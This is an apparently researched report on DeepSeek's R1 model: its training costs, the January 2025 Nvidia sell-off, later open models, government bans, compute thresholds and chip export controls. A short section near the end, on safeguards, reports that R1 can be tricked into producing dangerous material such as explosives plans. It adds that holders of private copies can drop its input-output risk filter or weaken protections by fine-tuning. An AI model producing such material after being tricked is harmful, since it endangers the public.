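| V3's run, $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run, if $20 million to $50 million | 4 to 9 | Yes, but the second cost is uncertain |
| Reasoning training, $0.29 million | OpenAI's base-model training, over $100 million | Over 340 | No, these are different stages |
| V3's run, $5.6 million | OpenAI's research computing in 2024, $5 billion | 900 | No, one run against a year's research |
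| A year of DeepSeek's operations, about $500 million | OpenAI's research computing in 2024, $5 billion | 10 | Roughly |

The $500 million in the last row is Interconnects' estimate and includes staff, while OpenAI's figure covers only computing, so the true ratio of OpenAI's spending to DeepSeek's is higher than ten. DeepSeek spent much less than OpenAI, but not a tiny amount. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, which isn't comparable to the cost of R1 either, because it covers a year of experiments and several finished models.

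### What it would cost to do again

For the capability floor, what DeepSeek spent matters less than what the next developer would have to spend to get the same result. That depends on where the developer starts:

| Starting point in January 2025 | What remains to be trained | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| R1's weights | Nothing | $0 |
| V3-Base and the published method | The reasoning stage | $0.29 million if the first attempt works |
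| The published papers alone | The base model and the reasoning stage | $5.9 million if everything works the first time |

The last two figures are minimums, because things rarely work the first time. Interconnects argues that V3's published cost would hold for outsiders only if DeepSeek had released all of its data and code. Otherwise, they would also have to extend the available open software and hire some expensive people.

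Followers can avoid some dead ends, but Chinese developers' accounts suggest that they still experiment a great deal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though both can learn from the leaders. At those companies' ratios of experimental to final-run spending, repeating V3 and R1 from the papers would have cost $26 million to $48 million in computing, plus salaries. Many large companies and most governments could afford that, but hardly any universities could.

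The price also falls over time. If training costs kept dropping fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, the two final runs would cost about $1.5 million in January 2026 and under $400,000 in January 2027. The cost of experiments may not fall as quickly, because a team new to this work still has to learn it.

Someone who only wants to use R1 pays for none of this training, whether DeepSeek spent $6 million or $60 million on it.

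## The stock market reaction of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value. Investors had become less confident that AI would need as many chips as they had assumed. Chip sales and spending on data centres kept growing through 2025 and most of 2026. Share prices reflect expected profits, so the fall can't show how far the capability floor rose, though people still cite it as a measure of how much R1 mattered.

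### From the release to the sell-off

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January, when the American stock market was closed. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release and climbed until 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's chat app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

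The next day Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 to $118.51, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*. Reports agree that the fall was about 17% but differ on how much market value Nvidia lost. The Edge Singapore gives $589 billion, California Insider $593.7 billion and The Washington Times (2025) about $560 billion. The first two figures probably differ only because they use different share counts, since a fall of $24.11 a share comes to $589 billion on 24.4 billion shares and $593.7 billion on 24.6 billion.

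By any of these figures, it was the largest one-day loss of market value any company had suffered. The previous record was Nvidia's own loss of $279 billion in September 2024. Both losses were so large in large part because of Nvidia's size, since a company worth $3.5 trillion loses $35 billion for each 1% fall in its share price.

| Share or index | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Marvell (chips) | −19% |
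| Nvidia (chips) | −17% |
| Broadcom (chips) | −17% |
| TSMC (makes Nvidia's chips) | −12% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −11% |
| AMD (chips) | −6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |

The figures for Marvell, Broadcom and Micron come from Intuition's *DeepSeek’s market shock*, and those for TSMC and AMD from Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*. The rest come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank. Power companies' shares fell too (Hansen and Alpert, 2025, *AI Stock Rout*). Investors had been buying them partly because data centres use so much electricity.

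### Why prices moved a week late

By 27 January, V3's $5.6 million training cost had been public for 32 days and R1 for four full trading days. Understanding AI cites this delay as a reason to doubt that DeepSeek caused the fall. Taboga thinks investors reacted only after seeing figures on the app's popularity and other people's analyses of the model. Taboga's explanation seems likely, since few investors read technical reports and the news that the app had overtaken ChatGPT was easy to understand.

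In a footnote that Willison quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suspected that users were drawn to R1 because it showed its chain of thought, which o1 hid. According to Data Center Dynamics, he also said that DeepSeek caused a stock market rout because it was Chinese.

DeepSeek most likely caused most of the fall, though other news may have contributed. Companies were reporting their quarterly results, and Milwaukee Independent mentions a recent rise in bond yields, which tends to push share prices down. But neither would easily explain why chip makers fell by 6% to 19% on a day when Meta rose and the S&P 500 lost only 1.5%. R1 was still the same model DeepSeek had released the Monday before, but more people had heard of it by the end of the weekend.

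### The argument that chip sales would fall

The reasoning that news reports attributed to investors had three steps:

1. DeepSeek had built a leading model very cheaply.
2. AI would therefore need less computing power than companies had planned for.
3. Nvidia would therefore sell fewer chips.

The claim about cost was partly right. The final training runs were cheap, but the $5.6 million figure left out earlier experiments, and V3 was at most about twice as cheap as the existing trend predicted. Chip sales forecasts that already allowed for that trend needed little correction. R1's price was more surprising, at about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1.

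More efficient training doesn't necessarily reduce AI's need for computing power. A developer whose training becomes four times as efficient can build the same model for a quarter of the cost, or spend the same amount on a better one. Customers may also use AI more when it gets cheaper. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

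Whether total use of computing power rises depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose each task comes to need a tenth of the computing power and its price falls to match. The elasticity of demand, ε, describes the response: when the price falls by a factor of k, use grows by a factor of k^ε. Total computing power then changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1):

| Elasticity of demand | Growth in use when the price falls tenfold | Total computing power |
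|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times | Halves |
| 1.0 | 10 times | Stays the same |
| 1.3 | 20 times | Doubles |

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares for this reason were in effect betting on an elasticity below one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took the opposite view, saying DeepSeek would add to demand. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", in which a model improves by using more computing power on each answer. Nvidia had an obvious interest in describing R1 this way, but reasoning models do write far more text per question than ordinary ones.

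Taboga's later figures show that OpenRouter handled 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026, about 109 times as many. Use of the closed models from four leading American developers grew 39-fold, though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

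Taboga calls this the "Jevons paradox in practice", which goes further than the evidence. The paradox requires cheaper AI to have caused the extra demand. But models also became much more capable over those eighteen months, and people began using them as agents, which take many more tokens per task. Demand might have grown nearly as much without DeepSeek. The figures do show that the feared drop in chip sales hadn't happened by the spring of 2026.

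Nvidia could also lose sales if customers switched to other chips, even while total demand grew. Fóri (2026), in *Nvidia vorbörslich unter Druck*, reports that Nvidia's shares came under pressure in July 2026 on news that DeepSeek was developing its own chips. R1 was not evidence of such a switch in January 2025, because DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia's chips.

### Event studies of the release

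An event study is designed to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves share prices. It estimates how much a share would normally have moved that day, given the rest of the market, and subtracts this from the actual move to get the abnormal return. For example, if Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, the S&P 500's 1.5% fall would predict a 3% fall in Nvidia. Nvidia fell 17%, so its abnormal return would be −14%. This slightly understates the effect, because Nvidia's own fall helped pull the index down.

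Zhao used this method to test whether companies that use AI had gained from R1. Zhao sorted American companies by how often they mentioned generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, leaving out AI developers and their hardware suppliers, and then added up each company's abnormal returns over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January. Companies that mentioned generative AI more often than the median company had total abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others. The difference was larger among companies that were short of money and among those with more reason to keep their data private, which fits the idea that they valued a cheap model they could run themselves.

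AI developers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. That is much milder than Nvidia's fall because it averages many companies over six days.

Zhao puts the gain for the 733 companies most exposed to AI at $200 billion and calls this comparable to Nvidia's loss, though it is only about a third as large. The gain is relative to other companies, so the 733 companies' shares didn't necessarily rise by that amount. The draft is marked preliminary. The six days began just after Donald Trump's inauguration, amid much talk of tariffs, but Zhao found no significant effect when sorting companies by their mentions of tariffs instead of their exposure to AI.

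*Silicon Disruption* (2025), a smaller study of American chip makers, also found a significant negative reaction. Such a reaction was unusual for a new model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 major AI releases and finds that the shares most sensitive to AI use tended to outperform the least sensitive ones around those dates. It counts R1 twice, once for the release and once for its "market recognition" a week later.

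### Spending after the fall

Within two weeks of the sell-off, the four largest buyers of AI chips had announced their spending plans for 2025. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) put the combined total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $320 billion, and they went on to spend far more than that:

| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | Change on the year before |
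|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $151 billion | – |
| 2024 | $246 billion | +63% |
| 2025, as planned in February | Over $320 billion | +30% |
| 2025, actual | About $416 billion | +69% |
| 2026, as planned in October | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% |

The actual figure for 2025 is the sum of the company totals in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the 2026 plans are from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Sources differ on which leases to count, so the growth rates are approximate. After DeepSeek's release, the bank UBS raised its 2025 forecast from $280 billion to $302 billion, which was still more than $100 billion too low.

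The plans of February 2025 are weak evidence against the investors' argument, because some predated the sell-off. Microsoft's chief executive had already promised to spend $80 billion when he spoke in Davos in January. The 2026 figures are better evidence, since by then the companies had had more than a year to cut back. Only part of this money goes on chips. Alphabet said about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres, and the rest on servers and networking equipment.

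By late 2026, investors worried that the companies were spending too much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, partly blames such worries for the Nasdaq's 2.9% fall on 30 October.

Nvidia had only partly recovered by early February 2025, but a year after R1's release it was worth nearly $5 trillion, according to Fintool. *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its shares fell by more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November 2026, despite strong results. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) links the early part of that fall to an investigation of Nvidia's chief executive, a report of chips reaching China, and high inflation. Nvidia's revenue is therefore a better test of the January 2025 argument than its share price on any later date.

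### How markets treated later Chinese models

The closest parallel to R1 came on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Taboga compares the two:

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Not listed | −35.1% |

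The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the heaviest losses in July 2026 were at rival Chinese AI developers. Taboga attributes the difference to price. R1 was far cheaper than o1, which raised doubts about how much computing power AI would need. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but several times that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. K3 looked like a new competitor for companies selling similar models and gave investors little reason to expect lower chip sales.

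The pattern fits this explanation, but these are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. A wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected the July figures. The comparison still counts against Amodei's suggestion that DeepSeek's nationality caused the rout, since Moonshot is also Chinese and Nvidia fell much less.

No later DeepSeek model caused as large a one-day fall in Nvidia's share price as R1 did. *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (Sen, 2026) describes a 9.26% drop on 5 November 2026 as the stock's worst day since January 2025, so no DeepSeek release between those dates can have caused a larger one.

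### What a share price can measure

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future, with distant profits counting for less. A simple formula for a company whose profits grow at a steady rate is:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. If r is 10% and g is 7%, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. Lowering g to 6.4% reduces that to 28 times, a fall of 17%. Investors could therefore have cut Nvidia's value by 17% while still expecting its profits to grow 6.4% a year.

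Investors might also have thought there was a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would turn out to be worth half as much, which would explain the same 17% drop. Nvidia's sales later rose, so the bad outcome didn't happen, but the worry may still have been reasonable.

Neither calculation includes how capable any model is. The capability floor rose on 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1's weights, and didn't move on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Open models have since raised the floor by nearly twice as much as R1 did, with no comparable one-day fall in Nvidia's shares. A capable open model can lower the value of companies that sell AI and raise the value of those that use it. It can move a chip maker's value in either direction, depending on how investors expect demand for chips to change.

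Reports at the time made it easy to confuse Nvidia's share price with the state of AI capability. Hansen and Alpert, for example, wrote that worries about "Western AI dominance" had spread through the markets. Nvidia's record loss did not show that the American lead had gone, because o1 was still slightly ahead of R1 on general capability and Nvidia doesn't sell a rival chatbot. Nor did Nvidia's recovery show that R1 hadn't mattered, since anyone could still download the weights when the company was worth nearly $5 trillion.

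The app's popularity is no better a measure of the floor. The app ran on DeepSeek's own servers, so the company could have offered it free, and probably reached first place, without releasing any weights.

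## Whether R1 made a lasting difference and whether compute rules could have prevented it

Without R1, the public would probably have waited about three months longer for a model as capable. Nobody can withdraw the copies, but by July 2025 other developers had released better open models, so R1 no longer affected the capability floor. Its training used too little computing power to reach the thresholds in European and American rules. Chip export controls would probably have had to begin by 2021 to prevent R1.

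### The next open model of the same standard

R1's direct contribution lasted until the day some other company would have released an equally good open model. Nobody can observe that day, because it belongs to a history without R1. The models that did come out give some idea of when it might have been:

| Model | Published | Days after R1 | Downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 20 January 2025 | 0 | No |
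| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 5 March 2025 | 44 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 29 April 2025 | 99 | Yes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 5 August 2025 | 197 | Yes |

QwQ-32B gives the lowest estimate of how much sooner R1 made its level of capability public. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *QwQ-32B* (2025), Alibaba's team claimed that the model performed comparably to R1 with about a twentieth of the parameters. If that was right, and if Alibaba would have finished the model on the same day without R1, then R1 made the difference of only 44 days. Alibaba had started work on the QwQ line before R1 came out, since it released a preview in November 2024. VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source model QwQ-32B matches DeepSeek-R1* describes the line as the company's answer to o1.

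The claim of equal quality is less certain. Alibaba (2025) lists benchmarks for mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools, plus one mixed test. None tests recall of obscure facts, as SimpleQA does, and a model with 32 billion parameters would probably do worse than R1 on SimpleQA. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a safer match. It came within 0.2 points of R1 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, although it was 2.5 points behind in the October 2025 table.

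The long bound applies if none of the Chinese reasoning models released after R1 would have appeared without it. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released on 5 April 2025, would not have replaced R1, since it scored 133.5 on the October table, against 138.0 for R1. The next candidate is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released 197 days after R1. OpenAI described the larger of the two gpt-oss models as close to o4-mini in reasoning, and o4-mini scored above R1.

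#### Why the later models are impure evidence

DeepSeek published its method along with the weights, so every later developer could learn from it. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Alibaba trained QwQ-32B partly with rule-based checks on answers, as DeepSeek had trained R1. R1-Zero's training took just over eight days, so Alibaba had time to borrow from the R1 paper before releasing QwQ-32B in March. If it did, QwQ-32B would have come later without R1, and the 44 days between the two releases understate how much sooner R1 made this level of capability public.

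R1 may also have delayed some releases. A company with a slightly weaker open model ready in February 2025 had little reason to publish it once R1 was out, and might have kept training until it had something better. In that case, the model that would have taken R1's place was never released. This effect is probably smaller than the borrowing, but it works in the opposite direction.

Work already well advanced when R1 was released on 20 January is better evidence. Moonshot published its report on Kimi k1.5, also a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, on the same day, so neither company can have copied the other's paper. Two closed models followed soon after, OpenAI's o3-mini on 31 January and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February. At their highest thinking settings, both scored slightly above R1 in Epoch AI's October table. Most of the work on these two models must have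 predated R1.

Several companies could therefore make a model like R1 in early 2025, but few were willing to give one away. Alibaba was willing, and had been publishing its models for some time. This is the main reason to put the estimate at roughly three months, nearer the short bound than the long one.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024, before R1 could influence the result, that open models lagged closed ones by one year. At that pace, an open equivalent of o1-preview would have arrived in September 2025, nearly eight months after R1. But Epoch AI based its estimate on earlier kinds of models, and Alibaba's November 2024 preview had already suggested that a one-year lag was too long for reasoning models.

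### Whether R1 led other companies to open their models

OpenAI's response is the clearest evidence that R1 made a lasting difference. Within two weeks of R1's release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). In his full answer, which Willison reproduces, Altman added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the matter wasn't its highest priority.

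Six months later OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Altman said that otherwise the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. This was one of several factors in the decision, "but that loomed large" (NDTV, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*). NDTV names DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples of these models. Kimi K2 came out less than a month before gpt-oss, so it can't have prompted the project.

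Altman had some reason to exaggerate, since a release that counters China is popular in Washington. But the remark from early 2025 came before OpenAI had anything to promote, and the two statements are consistent. R1 very likely led OpenAI to release gpt-oss sooner, and OpenAI might not have released it at all without pressure from Chinese models.

The change in OpenAI's policy was limited. It began giving away a good model but still sold a better one, GPT-5, which it launched in the same week and kept closed (Gordon, 2025, *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*).

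The case is weaker for Chinese companies. OODA Loop's *China’s Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley* describes a run of open models in 2025 that began with R1, followed by models from Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. That order doesn't show that R1 caused the later releases, and Alibaba had already published Qwen2.5 four months before R1. Moonshot is a stronger example because it withheld Kimi k1.5's weights in January 2025 but published Kimi K2's in July. It may well have changed course after seeing how much attention DeepSeek got.

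Chinese companies had other reasons to publish their models. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, point to low training costs, national prestige and the chance to undercut American laboratories' revenue. The Chinese government has also encouraged the practice. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, writes that China's State Council has ordered that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built. These motives could have led to open models without R1, though R1 made the benefits of publishing unusually clear.

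American companies have since put more money into open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a start-up that released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. By then American companies were competing with a dozen or so strong Chinese models, and R1's influence can no longer be separated from that of its successors.

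### Copies that no ban can reach

Scientific American reported that R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025. Most of those downloads probably left no complete copy that anyone kept, but only a few copies need to survive for R1 to remain available. Suppose one download in 10,000 left a complete copy that someone kept, for a total of 1,090, and each copy had an independent 99% chance of disappearing. The chance that all of them would disappear is 0.99^1,090, or about one in 57,000.

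Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called R1's release "a one-way ratchet forward" in a post quoted in Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal*. He meant partly that people could use R1 to turn other strong base models into reasoning models.

Governments acted against DeepSeek mostly by restricting their own staff. By July 2025, the Czech Republic, Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan, the Netherlands, the US Navy and NASA had issued bans or warnings on government use, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025). One main worry was that the app sends users' data to China. A ban on the app doesn't affect copies of the weights that people run on their own servers, and the data concern doesn't apply to those copies because they send nothing to DeepSeek. Airbnb defends its use of Chinese open models on these grounds, saying it runs them only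 through American providers.

Congress has set stricter rules for the government's own use of DeepSeek. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the act bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's AI, with case-by-case waivers, and requires guidelines for removing it from intelligence agencies' systems. According to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Pentagon ban covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek or High-Flyer, so it seems to include downloaded weights as well as the app, but only on the Pentagon's own systems.

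No American measure has yet stopped private users:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill, January 2025 | Ban imports of Chinese AI, including downloads | In committee, with no later action by June 2026 |
| Entity List, examined in 2025 | Put several Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist | Not done by October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act, October 2026 | Ban federal use of the models and of software that relies on them | Introduced in the House |
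| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act | Ban Pentagon use of models from ten Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Not yet law |
| Disclosure rule, November 2026 | Make companies say publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion |

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the harshest of these nine days after R1's release. It would have made downloading R1 a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals, according to TechInformed (2025). The latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), is the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee. Even if Congress had passed the bill within the month, it would have come too late to prevent the first copies, and it would not have applied to people in other countries.

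*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes an Axios report on the Commerce Department's interest in the Entity List and says that a listing would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology. The case of Z.ai, also called Zhipu, suggests otherwise. The company is already on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee reports that Z.ai released an open model in 2026 that a US standards agency called the most capable open model so far at hacking. A listing can make it harder to do business with a company, but it does not remove the company's weights from the internet.

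The Senate's definition of derived models is the most ambitious part of these proposals. It covers models whose weights or training data come substantially from a restricted model, through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was trained partly on R1's answers, might count if the final law includes this definition. Enforcement would be difficult, because a copied model can pass through several hands under new names. The House Homeland Security Committee contrasts such models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which inspectors can physically locate and which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove.

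By November 2026, American officials were considering requiring US firms to disclose their use of Chinese AI because this would discourage use without new restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

#### Safeguards on a copied model

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek warns that fine-tuning a public model could compromise its built-in protections. DeepSeek also concedes that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable.

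DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding a separate risk control system made it much safer. That system checks the model's inputs and outputs. DeepSeek can run it on its own website, but someone with a private copy of R1 can leave it out, with no fine-tuning needed.

### A permanent floor and a fading model

R1 put a permanent minimum under the capability floor. Its own importance was temporary. R1's direct contribution on any date is its score minus the score of the best other open model, or zero if the other model is better:

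contribution = the larger of (R1's score − best other open score) and 0

Based on scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 table, R1 raised the score of the best downloadable model from 133.13 to 139.86 on release day, a contribution of 6.7 points. By the end of April 2025, Qwen3-235B-A22B had reduced that contribution to 0.2 points. On 25 July, Alibaba released the Thinking version of that model, which scored 145.81. From then on R1's contribution was zero, because the best model people could download would have been just as good if R1 had no longer been available.

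By July 2026 an open model, Kimi K3, had topped a well-known leaderboard for website coding, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It did so within a day of its release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Someone who wants a capable model for a harmful purpose in 2026 has no particular reason to choose R1.

R1's indirect effects, through its method and its influence on other companies, may have lasted longer. They are much harder to measure because DeepSeek's rivals were already working on similar methods.

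### R1 and the computing thresholds

Several rules identify powerful models by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. The earlier check on V3's cost gave about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its pre-training. Epoch AI lists 3.4 × 10²⁴ for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1. The 0.6 × 10²⁴ difference is about what Epoch's early estimate of R1's reasoning training implies. DeepSeek's later figures suggest that this stage used far less, so R1's true total is probably close to V3's.

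The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. R1 used at most 40% of that. The American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 25 times R1's total. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, but the reporting requirement would not have applied to R1 anyway.

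The thresholds are a poor guide to capability, as Epoch AI's October 2025 figures show:

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU threshold? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 122.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (conversation version) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 128.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | No | 132.3 |
| R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No | 138.0 |
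| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | 138.0 |

R1 scored about ten points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the compute. It scored the same as xAI's Grok 3, which used nearly 90 times as much compute as R1.

Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴ operations would have covered R1, but also Anthropic's Claude 2, a 2023 model that scored 18 points lower, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 12 points lower. Regulators would then have to sort through many ordinary models to find the few that matter, and the threshold would still not cover distillation. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on R1's answers took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the EU threshold.

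Crossing a compute threshold doesn't stop a release. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can still publish the weights. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. But these duties began only in August 2025, when R1 had been public for more than six months.

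A second American rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, applied directly to model weights. The Commerce Department published it on 15 January 2025, five days before R1's release. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open models. Officials also intended to raise the limit for closed models as open models improved, because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. R1 was open, trained with far less compute than the limit, and made in China, any one of which would have put it outside the rule. The department announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, before the main requirements took effect.

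### What R1 shows about chip export controls

Many people took R1 as proof that American limits on chip sales to China had failed. In August 2025, Sam Altman said his instinct was that such controls don't work, according to *Altman warns U.S. AI lead slipping to China* (Buntz, 2025). The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* gives the reasons: the government may restrict the wrong thing, and China may build its own chip factories or find workarounds.

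DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips, which US export controls allowed until October 2023. R1 therefore shows that the first version of the controls left a large gap, but it can't show whether the stricter version works, because DeepSeek may have bought all the chips it needed before the rules changed.

Banning the H800 from the beginning might not have prevented R1, because High-Flyer already had the 10,000 A100 chips it bought in 2021. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 20% of that speed, 10,000 of them would have finished V3's pre-training in about 61 days, and at 10% in about four months. The older chips would have made the work harder, since they can't do the eight-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek relied on.

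Outside estimates suggest that DeepSeek's experiments took three to ten times as much computing as the final runs. If so, they would have kept the A100s busy for six to twenty months at the 20% speed. An early ban on the H800 might therefore have delayed R1 by many months, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

#### The case that the controls still matter

Defenders argue that the controls limit how many strong models a country can train and how many people it can serve, even if they can't stop one company from training one good model. Dario Amodei made this argument in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He predicted that the most advanced systems would soon need millions of chips, so a few thousand bought early or smuggled would not be enough.

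The number of chips matters because serving users can take more of them than training does. R1 does about 74 billion operations per token, two for each active parameter, so a long mathematical answer of 8,793 tokens takes 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. An H800 running at a tenth of its maximum speed, a plausible rate for this work, could produce about 13,000 such answers a day. If ten million people each asked ten hard questions a day, DeepSeek would need about 7,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 that trained V3 and the 512 that trained R1. Ordinary questions take fewer tokens, but agents can use far more.

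DeepSeek's own statements support the view that chips were its main constraint. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company said the model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. Liang and DeepSeek had some interest in saying this, since it makes their results more impressive, but it also meant admitting a weakness.

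The training figures for 2025 are consistent with export controls having limited Chinese developers' compute. Epoch AI's estimates for Qwen3-235B-A22B, Z.ai's GLM 4.5 and Kimi K2 are all between 3.0 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, more than a hundred times as much. Smaller budgets and more efficient designs explain some of that difference, so it can't all be due to the controls.

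In 2026 the evidence became more mixed. The International Business Times reported in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing Moonshot's chips to their limit, as defenders of compute rules would expect. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, says that Chinese laboratories work close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", which either side can cite. Bloomberg reported in September that DeepSeek was planning a data centre with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. If those chips arrive and work well, Altman's prediction about workarounds will look much more plausible.

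The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. If so, distillation saves Chinese developers a lot of computing and makes chip limits less effective. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October 2026 and said they had cut the reasoning text that others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that will be some evidence for the committee's claim.

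Chip controls are most useful for goals that depend on quantity, such as limiting how many AI agents a rival can run at once. They are much less useful for holding down the capability floor, which depends only on the best open model. A country with enough chips to make one strong model a year can raise the floor as far as a country with enough to make ten, if it publishes that model. The controls could still hold the floor down if making one leading model came to require more chips than any developer willing to publish its weights could get. Kimi K3's results suggest that this hadn't happened by July 2026.
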